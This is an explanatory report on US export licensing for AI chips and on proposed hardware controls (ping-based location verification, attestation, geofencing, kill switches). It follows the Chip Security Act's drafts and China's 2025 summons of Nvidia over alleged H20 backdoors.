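# Resistance by Chip Vendors and Host States to US-Mandated Hardware Security Controls

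## US chip export licences and the controls they could require

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). To ship them to certain countries, or to certain buyers anywhere, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. China is the main target, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips there through third countries.

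Since 2024, researchers and members of Congress have proposed a new kind of condition on exports of controlled chips. The chips themselves would have to help show where they are, or work badly in unauthorised locations. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has resisted parts of the proposals, as have China's cyberspace regulator and, by some accounts, buyers in the Gulf. They object that such controls amount to tracking, backdoors or remote US leverage.

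### What a licence covers

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their performance. It measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by the policy researcher Burga, counts 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, as 26.9 million TPP, or about 15,800 each.

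Whether a chip export needs a licence also depends on the buyer and the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS sees a higher than normal risk in those countries of diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

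A licence application can take up to 90 days. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the export regulations on licensing, officials may first check that the buyer exists and is reliable. They may also ask the host state, where the chips will be located, for an assurance about how they will be used. BIS can then approve the sale with conditions. The licence covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application, so the buyer cannot resell the chips without new permission. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, but doing so does not switch off chips already running in a foreign data centre.

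The January 2026 terms for sales to China illustrate what BIS requires in practice. BIS agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. In return, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American orders and that the computing power sent to China in a given product will not exceed half of what US customers have received. Exporters must also list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe the buyer's customer screening and physical security. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. None of these terms requires the chip to transmit any information after the customer installs it.

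### What BIS can see after shipment

BIS knows most about a chip on the day it is exported. After that, it relies on company records, tips and a small number of visits. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026) noted in an audit that officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. These officers work abroad, and BIS's *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) commits them to respect the host state's laws as far as possible. In practice, this gives the host government considerable influence over their access to sites.

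Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are largely guesswork. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a model that extrapolates from press reports, so it is weak evidence of the actual number. Smugglers reportedly used crude methods, setting up shell companies abroad and relabelling shipments as tea or toys. More recently, BIS described the indictment of three executives of the server maker Super Micro as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, involving billions of dollars' worth of servers sent through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

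Enforcement is getting more money. Congress approved a 23% rise in BIS's 2026 budget, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and Mondaq reports that the agency wants 40 more officers abroad.

A Chinese company can also use a chip remotely, without the chip being moved. From 2009 BIS held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule restricts some of this remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s by Burga's conversion, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

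### Who wants what

Nvidia wants to sell as widely as the law allows and to keep its customers' trust that nobody else controls what they have bought. BIS has two competing aims. When it announced the November rule, it spoke of both promoting American technology around the world and closing the routes by which restricted users gain access to it (BIS, 2026).

Many members of Congress want firmer enforcement, mainly through the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025 that would require "chip security mechanisms", starting with location checks. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, objects to chips that a foreign power could track or disable, and it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as an early warning of the commercial cost of such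 features.

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want large numbers of chips and a supply that Washington cannot easily interrupt. In Malaysia, another host state, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in December 2026 that he would accept US conditions on where American companies send the chips they make in the country, but not the same limits on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

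### The possible controls, from least to most intrusive

Some controls report information, and a person must then decide what to do about it. Others disable the chip or limit what it can do.

Inspections and certifications are the mildest controls, and BIS already uses both. A certification records what a company has promised, and an inspection shows whether the chips were in the racks on a particular day, but neither can stop anyone from moving them the day after. Host governments and vendors can help US officials with monitoring and inspections. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia reportedly sent field inspectors to customers in Asia to check that they were genuine businesses (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

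Location verification shows where a chip is, or at least rules out some locations, without disabling the chip. In the version researchers discuss most, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them. The vendor, BIS or a contractor could run the servers. Burga puts the precision at tens to hundreds of miles and notes that the exchange contains no information about the customer's work.

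It is harder to know what to conclude when a chip stops responding. Burga would treat this as a lead for investigators, while CSIS points out that some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run every chip they own. Both are right, and a licence could settle much of the difference. A missed response proves very little unless the buyer has agreed in advance to respond every month, in which case an unexplained failure to do so is itself a breach.

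Attestation identifies a chip and the software it is running. The chip's root of trust, the part that holds its secret identity key, signs a report that an outsider can verify. The vendor is well placed to verify it because it knows which keys belong to genuine chips. Attestation can reveal a counterfeit chip or altered software, but not a chip's location. It does not prevent anything unless someone makes a service depend on the result.

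Outside key control is the mildest of the controls that can block activity on a chip. Confidential computing lets a customer run a workload in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. The data and the AI model arrive encrypted, and the workload cannot start until the key holder releases the cryptographic keys. If the key holder is outside the host state, a foreign company or government may be able to withhold them. The key holder learns which machines request keys and can block the workloads that need them. The operator can still use the rest of the chip's capacity to run any other program.

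Checks on what a chip is computing only report, but buyers have good reason to dislike them more than location checks, because what a laboratory is training may be its most valuable secret. In one form, which Burga calls metering, the chip keeps a record of its use, from which an outsider could detect a forbidden activity such as training a very large model. The vendor would probably have to build the meter, and either the vendor or a regulator could read it. A cloud company's customer records can serve part of the same purpose. Burga wants meters that flag violations without revealing sensitive data, but he accepts that some of these mechanisms need years of research before anyone can rely on them.

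Geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work worse, outside a permitted area. One design uses a digital operating licence, separate from the export licence, that expires unless the vendor or a regulator renews it. Burga's draft rule would let BIS reward chips that lose much of their performance on reaching a forbidden destination, for example through slower links between chips. Slower links would most affect the training of large models, where thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. A geofence can apply its preset rule without reporting anything to anyone, but a false alarm could slow an honest customer's data centre.

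A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. It does not report the chip's location or activity. The vendor or government that controls the switch decides when to use it, and the mechanism does not limit its use to cases of smuggling. A buyer therefore has to consider that the controller might use it in a trade dispute or a war. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and barred features that could disable a chip without due process, but it left open the possibility of slowing chips down after further study.

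Kill switches and backdoors are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections without the owner's consent. It may let an intruder copy data for years without disabling anything. A kill switch that the seller discloses in the contract is not a backdoor, because it is not hidden, but a secret kill switch would be both. An openly disclosed location check need not be either. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) cites software experts who believe that Nvidia could build one without weakening its chips' security. Badly written code could still give an attacker a way in, whatever its purpose.

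### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose that BIS licenses the sale of 1,000 H100s, worth about $25 million at the price Burga uses, to a Malaysian cloud company with no American parent. Six months later, the company breaks the licence by selling the chips through a front company to a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS would probably not have approved that sale, because it still presumes refusal for chips that reach China from a third country. Each control would give the US something different if used alone.

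| Control | What the US would learn | What the US could do to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and certification | Nothing, until an inspector finds the racks empty | Nothing, though it could punish the company and refuse it further licences |
| Location verification | That the chips have gone silent, or no longer reply fast enough to prove that they are in Malaysia; a quick reply to a server in Hong Kong would place them nearby | Nothing |
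| Attestation | If they connect, that these are the same 1,000 chips, and whether their software has changed | Nothing |
| Outside key control | That the Malaysian machines have stopped asking for keys | Block any workload that needs those keys; the new owner could run others |
| Checks on computing | What sort of work the chips are doing, if the records still get out | Nothing |
| Geofencing | Possibly nothing | Leave them to slow down or stop by themselves, unless the new owner has defeated the mechanism |
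| Kill switch | Nothing; someone must first discover the move | Disable them, if the command arrives |

A buyer in Shenzhen would probably keep the chips off the internet, which would stop them from sending reports or receiving a kill command. An expiring operating licence would still limit the buyer, because the chips slow down when no renewal arrives. Burga nevertheless advises against relying on any such mechanism to sell chips to China, because a determined state might break it.

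More simply, the Malaysian company could leave all 1,000 chips in place and rent 800 to a Chinese AI laboratory. Such a rental has also required a licence since November 2026, but the chips would pass every location check. To detect it, the US would need the company's customer records or some information about what the chips were computing.

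## Location checks and the first bill to require them, 2024 to July 2025

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, described the most promising way to check a chip's location. The method, ping-based location verification, uses the time a chip takes to reply to a signal. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply cannot have come from far away. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act the following year, in May 2025.

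### How a ping check works

A check needs a chip with a network connection and a trusted server, known as a landmark server. It has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip's root of trust signs the number with the chip's secret identity key, and the chip sends the signed number back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the right chip answered. The new number shows that it answered this message and did not repeat an old reply.
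4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so only half of the measured time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

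Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur checks the 1,000 H100s that BIS licensed for Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,540 km away in a straight line, so a reply from there would take at least 25.4 ms, however good the connection. Any faster reply rules Shenzhen out. To rule out the rest of China, the server would have to require a reply within about 19 ms, because the southern tip of the island province of Hainan is only about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A data centre near Singapore, some 300 km from the server, could in theory reply in 3 ms, so an honest owner there could easily meet that limit.

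A slow reply proves much less. A reply after 30 ms shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The chip might be in China, or it might be nearby on a congested connection. Data also seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traces a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, via Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The paper also gives an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply after 356 ms would place a chip within 35,600 km of Seoul. Since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, that reply would not narrow down the chip's location.

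The check can therefore rule out that a chip is in China but cannot prove that it is there. This limit affects customers as well as BIS, because an honest company with a poor connection could fail month after month and would then need another way to prove where its chips are.

### The early case for checks

IAPS compared timing with two other ways of locating a chip. A satellite receiver can be accurate to about three metres, but cheap equipment can fake the signals, and they may not reach a chip inside a data centre. A chip's network surroundings, such as its internet address or nearby wifi routers, can place it within a few hundred metres, but its owner can disguise them. Timing has an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km but is much harder to fake.

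That is too coarse for finding a lost chip. IAPS considered that problem unsolved and recommended timing for the narrower purpose of showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Its worked example uses measured internet delays and a landmark server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, so it must be within 933 km of the server. That limit is more than twice the real distance, but it still excludes China. (The circle includes part of North Korea, which IAPS dismissed because the country has so little connection to the global internet.) If the owner resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way delay rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, which gives an investigator a reason to ask questions.

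IAPS estimated in the paper that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It thought that a few dozen servers would cover the world, most of them in places close to China or Russia. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain. At those prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, far less than the Malaysian company paid for its chips. The itemised costs exclude the salaries of the investigators who would have to follow up every failed check.

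IAPS also expected the check to work on existing chips, because Nvidia's chips already contained security modules that a software update could probably adapt. A start-up's test has since given this some support. According to Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, the company programmed an H100 to contact Google data centres around the world and located the chip to within 500 km. That precision would distinguish Malaysia from China, but not the Polish port of Gdansk from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, which IAPS puts about 100 km apart.

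IAPS expected the location check to deter companies that fear discovery, and probably also better-funded smugglers who want to stay hidden. A state that does not mind being caught could defeat it, though at some expense and with some risk of mistakes. IAPS compares the system to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it. The chip's secret key is another weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

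The paper can support either side of the dispute that later divided Washington from Nvidia and Beijing. IAPS insisted that its system would not allow invasive monitoring and that owners would use it to back up their claims about roughly where their chips were. IAPS also listed steps regulators might eventually take against chips that failed the check, including shutting them down remotely or slowing the links between them. Those steps would need further controls on the chip, but a foreign buyer who suspected that location checks would lead to geofencing could still cite the paper's description of them.

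### CSET's more cautious assessment

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published a more cautious study, *Tracking AI Chips*. It judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The candidates included video inspections, inventory software, posting chips back for examination, and satellite and network methods. Only ping checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

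CSET then compared the cost of inspections and pings. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET authors, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result still depends on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, it does not depend on any single guess about prices or smuggling rates. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centre when a chip fails a location check.

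IAPS's cost figure for a ping system covered a small network of servers. CSET sounded less encouraging, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but it had in mind an enforcement system that also included an approved operator and inspectors.

Much of CSET's advice concerns who should run that system. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and BIS could make one compulsory after a trial period. CSET also says one body should be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after the chip changes hands. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. As Feldgoise explained in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), a server company may sell to a buyer that seems legitimate but is actually in China.

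CSET would accept BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party as operator of the servers, but it prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran the servers, it would be looking for smugglers among its own customers, and foreign buyers would have little reason to welcome servers owned by the US government.

CSET estimates that even a well-run system would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CSET expects the check to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

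Some critics reject location checks altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside devices and servers in data centres that outsiders cannot easily understand. That is a weak objection to ping checks, which can test a chip's location occasionally rather than track it continuously. The article makes a stronger argument that a chip's location does not show whom it serves. The Malaysian company could pass a location check and still rent its chips to a Chinese laboratory.

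CSET's position is the most convincing of the three. BIS officers can make so few visits abroad that even a crude test could help them decide where to go. The test's value still depends on BIS having enough officers to make the visits, and adding servers would not make up for a shortage.

### The January 2025 rule and the Chip Security Act

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, made proof of where chips were a condition of some bulk authorisations. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes countries such as China as locked out entirely. Most of the world, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between and faced limits on quantity. A bulk authorisation let a company install more chips and replaced the separate licence for each shipment.

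The condition was never tested in practice because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

By then Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, had introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. The press was reporting large smuggling cases at the time. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Congress had still not passed the bill in November 2026, when it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker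 Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) applied to far more buyers than the January condition had. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification for every covered chip before anyone exported it or transferred it to a new owner abroad. The requirement depended on the type of chip and made no exception for friendly countries, so chips for Germany and Malaysia alike would need a check.

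Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could verify a chip's location and ownership itself and keep a register of every exported chip with its location and current user. IAPS had recommended such a register because it makes a false location much harder to keep up.

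The May bill would also require Commerce to study, within a year, what to add to the location checks. Commerce would have to consider "workload verification methods", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If it found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have two years to make them compulsory. The bill did not itself require a kill switch or a geofence, but it would let Commerce require either without another vote in Congress.

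The bill's opening section offered host states a possible benefit, suggesting that better detection of smuggling could lead to looser controls and to larger, faster shipments for more countries. The bill did not require BIS to make these changes. Commerce would only have to include recommendations for more flexibility in its annual reports to Congress.

Some supporters of location checks favoured a lighter approach. In June 2025, CNAS called on chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China. It separately asked BIS to require notice of exports and changes of ownership.

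### What changed in the July draft

Two months after the bill was introduced, a draft replacement was circulating in the House. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, kept the location requirement but weakened many of the provisions around it.

| Provision | Bill of 15 May | Draft of 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
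| Basic duty | Chips "outfitted with" security mechanisms | Chips "secured by" security mechanisms |
| Aim of the second-stage study | To stop unauthorised use, access or exploitation | To stop diversion |
| Study of workload checks and of altering illegally acquired chips | Required | Apparently deleted |
| What follows from the study | New requirements | Incentives, although a clause making the mechanisms compulsory remains |
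| Register of chips, locations and users | Commerce may keep one | No change |
| Kill switches, geofencing and hardware trackers | No clause | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
| Foreign competition | No clause | Yearly assessment and a possible waiver |

The longer deadline made the requirement more realistic, because even a software check needs development, testing and a network of servers. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* counts a method as near-term if the government or industry could implement it in about a year.

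The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" affects what a company would have to do. "Outfitted with" suggests adding a feature to the chip itself, though a company might have argued for other methods because the May bill's definition included physical security. The July draft resolved the ambiguity by listing acceptable mechanisms, including regular on-site audits, ping checks and any other method that Commerce considers reliable enough. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that audits would let data centres stay off the internet.

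Another option on the list was open only to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. They could certify from time to time that they had accounted for all their chips, provided that Commerce was satisfied with their control over the chips. An American cloud company could use this option for a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would have to accept audits, pings or something equivalent. For host states that want their own cloud industry, this difference may matter more than the technical details of the check.

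The second stage became narrower. "Unauthorised use" could cover a Chinese laboratory renting chips that had never left Malaysia, whereas "diversion" mainly describes chips that have reached the wrong place or owner. The July draft still contains the lines on workload checks and on altering illegally acquired chips, but it renumbers the next clause, which suggests that its drafters meant to delete both.

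The bill is less clear about what would happen after the study. One passage replaces new requirements with incentives, such as faster licences for chips with better security. Under a later paragraph, however, Commerce still "shall" require the mechanisms it finds appropriate. The drafters edited that paragraph but kept the obligation, so a company could not safely assume that the second stage had become voluntary.

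The new clause on kill switches is the best known of the changes, and people often overstate it. It provides that nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or weaken its cybersecurity. It also covers compulsory trackers built into the hardware. The clause limits what Commerce must do under this Act, but it does not stop the department from using other powers or a company from adding such a feature voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* is therefore wrong to conclude that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The May House text offered even less protection and lacked the due-process safeguard that CSIS attributed to the original bill.

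The register of who was using each chip was the same in the May and July texts. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, but both texts also let Commerce verify locations "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". A foreign government that objected to US tracking would have as much reason to object to the July text as to the May text.

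Other additions addressed the concerns of chip companies. Manufacturers that only produce other companies' designs would be exempt, as would products not marketed for AI data centres, including many gaming chips. Each year, Commerce would assess how American chips were competing with foreign ones. It could extend US rules to certain chips made abroad. If rivals still undermined the Act's aims, it could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver could therefore relieve American vendors of the requirements if customers began to prefer foreign chips without location checks.

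### Who influenced the draft

Neither China's reaction nor Nvidia's public campaign can explain these changes, because both came after the date on the draft. China's regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks after that date, at the end of July, and Nvidia published its refusal to build kill switches and backdoors in August.

Lobbying by the wider industry is a more plausible cause. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby group TechNet and other organisations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill in July, though their letter may have arrived too late to influence a draft dated 15 July. The content of the draft is better evidence. It exempts contract manufacturers and consumer products, includes a waiver for foreign competition and offers American cloud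 companies a certification route. These provisions all address commercial worries, and people who know the industry probably helped shape them. The clause on kill switches could have come from the same companies, or from the bill's sponsors trying to reassure buyers abroad.

The White House was also moving towards location checks. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, directed officials to explore location verification for advanced chips, as the CAIS Action Fund notes. The plan set no deadline and did not commit the administration to the Chip Security Act. By 5 August, Marketplace was reporting that the administration was considering whether to require location trackers on high-end chips.

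## China's regulator questions the H20, from July 2025

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had backdoors. The CAC based its questions on statements by American politicians and experts about Nvidia's chips. No US law or rule required a location check on the H20.

### A chip built to fit the export rules

In October 2023, BIS tightened its performance limits, which ruled out the A800 and H800, the chips Nvidia had been making for China. Nvidia designed the H20 to replace them and stay under the new limits. The H20 has about 2,400 TPP, BIS's measure of performance, or 15% of an H100's. But it has more memory than the H100 and slightly faster access to it. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can do inference, which means running a finished AI model for its users. The H20 was therefore better at inference than one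 would expect from its TPP, though much less suited to training large models.

US policy on the H20 changed direction twice in four months. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July, the company said officials had promised to grant the licences. BIS began issuing them in early August, and on 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The announced terms did not include a tracker or an off switch.

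Beijing did not treat the reversal as a favour. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" product and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the chip's return.

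### The summons

The CAC said that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua published by China Daily. The regulator also said that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's chip-tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It asked the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to the translation in TRT World (2025).

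The CAC did not identify the lawmakers or the experts. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to a May proposal by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, to have Nvidia build tracking into its chips. It also mentions the AI Action Plan, which the White House published eight days before the summons. Reuters reported in May that Foster and independent specialists believed Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If the CAC was relying on that report, it would explain why the statement paired tracking with remote shutdown.

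Each of the three laws lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, but a summons is not a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The articles on summonses fit Nvidia's case poorly because they cover companies that run networks or process data, and Nvidia was selling hardware. However, another article of the Cybersecurity Law covers suppliers who fail to fix or report flaws in their products.

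The more serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of buying them. In July 2025 the CAC had not announced a review of Nvidia, but Geopolitechs wrote that one was likely if the US government kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia's answers did not satisfy the CAC.

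Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### What was known about the H20 itself

Some news reports made the allegation sound firmer than it was. *CX Briefing* (2025), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, said the CAC had asserted that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because tracking and shutdown technologies were built into it. In its statement, the CAC said that these technologies were mature for Nvidia's chips and then asked about risks in the H20. The technologies could be mature without being built into the H20.

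The part about tracking had some basis. A start-up programmed Nvidia's H100 to reveal its rough location, and the H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation, so it could very likely do the same. But that test shows only that someone who controls the machine can find out where it is, not that Nvidia or the US government could do so without the owner's knowledge.

The CAC had much less evidence for remote shutdown. It described no case of anyone disabling an H20 remotely. IAPS and the drafters of the May bill had both treated disabling or altering chips as a future possibility, which suggests that neither knew of a switch the US could already use. Such proposals were good reasons for a Chinese official to worry about the chips Nvidia might sell in 2027, but they are very little evidence about the H20, which Nvidia had designed in 2023.

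Direct evidence of a backdoor would have come from testing the chip. A laboratory could record everything an H20 server sends over a network and look for messages that its software does not explain. It could also examine the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, or search for a command that disables the chip. Chinese companies had been buying H20s since 2024, so the authorities had plenty of chips to test, but the CAC reported no such test in its statement. The next day, experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) praised Beijing's "zero tolerance" of backdoors but said the risks would hurt Nvidia "if validated". One of them, Pan Helin, sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry.

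Chinese officials commented on US chip controls several times in 2026, but none of the comments described below includes a technical finding about the H20. The allegation therefore remains unproven, though no supplier could fully provide the proof against it that the CAC had asked for. A hidden shutdown function might do nothing until it received the right signal, so a clean test would not rule one out. Even if Nvidia handed over its design files, it could not prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contained nothing else.

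### Trackers hidden in shipments

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Some trackers were on the shipping boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers themselves. According to Reuters' sources, investigators used them only for selected shipments.

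This kind of tracker is a separate device, with its own power source and transmitter, that shows where a box or server has gone. It has no connection to the chip's secret identity key, cannot tell one chip from another and cannot affect what the chip computes. A buyer who finds the tracker can throw it away, and a smuggler who moves the chips to another server leaves it behind. A location check that uses the chip's own root of trust would still work after the chip changed servers, if the new owner connected it to a network. It could also apply to every customer, whereas investigators have to choose which boxes to track.

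The report gave Chinese officials a fair reason to distrust the US government, which had put devices in commercial goods without telling the buyers. It did not support the claim about the H20. If anything, it points slightly the other way, because investigators with a secret way to locate Nvidia's chips would have had less need to hide trackers in the boxes. (They might have lacked access to a feature that only Nvidia or an intelligence agency could use, so the point should not be pressed too far.)

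### What China let its companies buy

Soon after the summons, which did not ban the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China.

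Sales of the H20 never recovered. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of it before the US block. In the August–October quarter, when it again had US licences to sell the chip to China, it sold about $50 million worth.

In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. The following month, BIS began considering applications case by case under the terms set out earlier, and the US imposed a 25% tariff on the chips when they passed through the country on their way to China. By May 2026, the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

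This time Beijing controlled H200 imports more openly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might cover fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong, three times the reported import limit. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run the chips that had to stay there.

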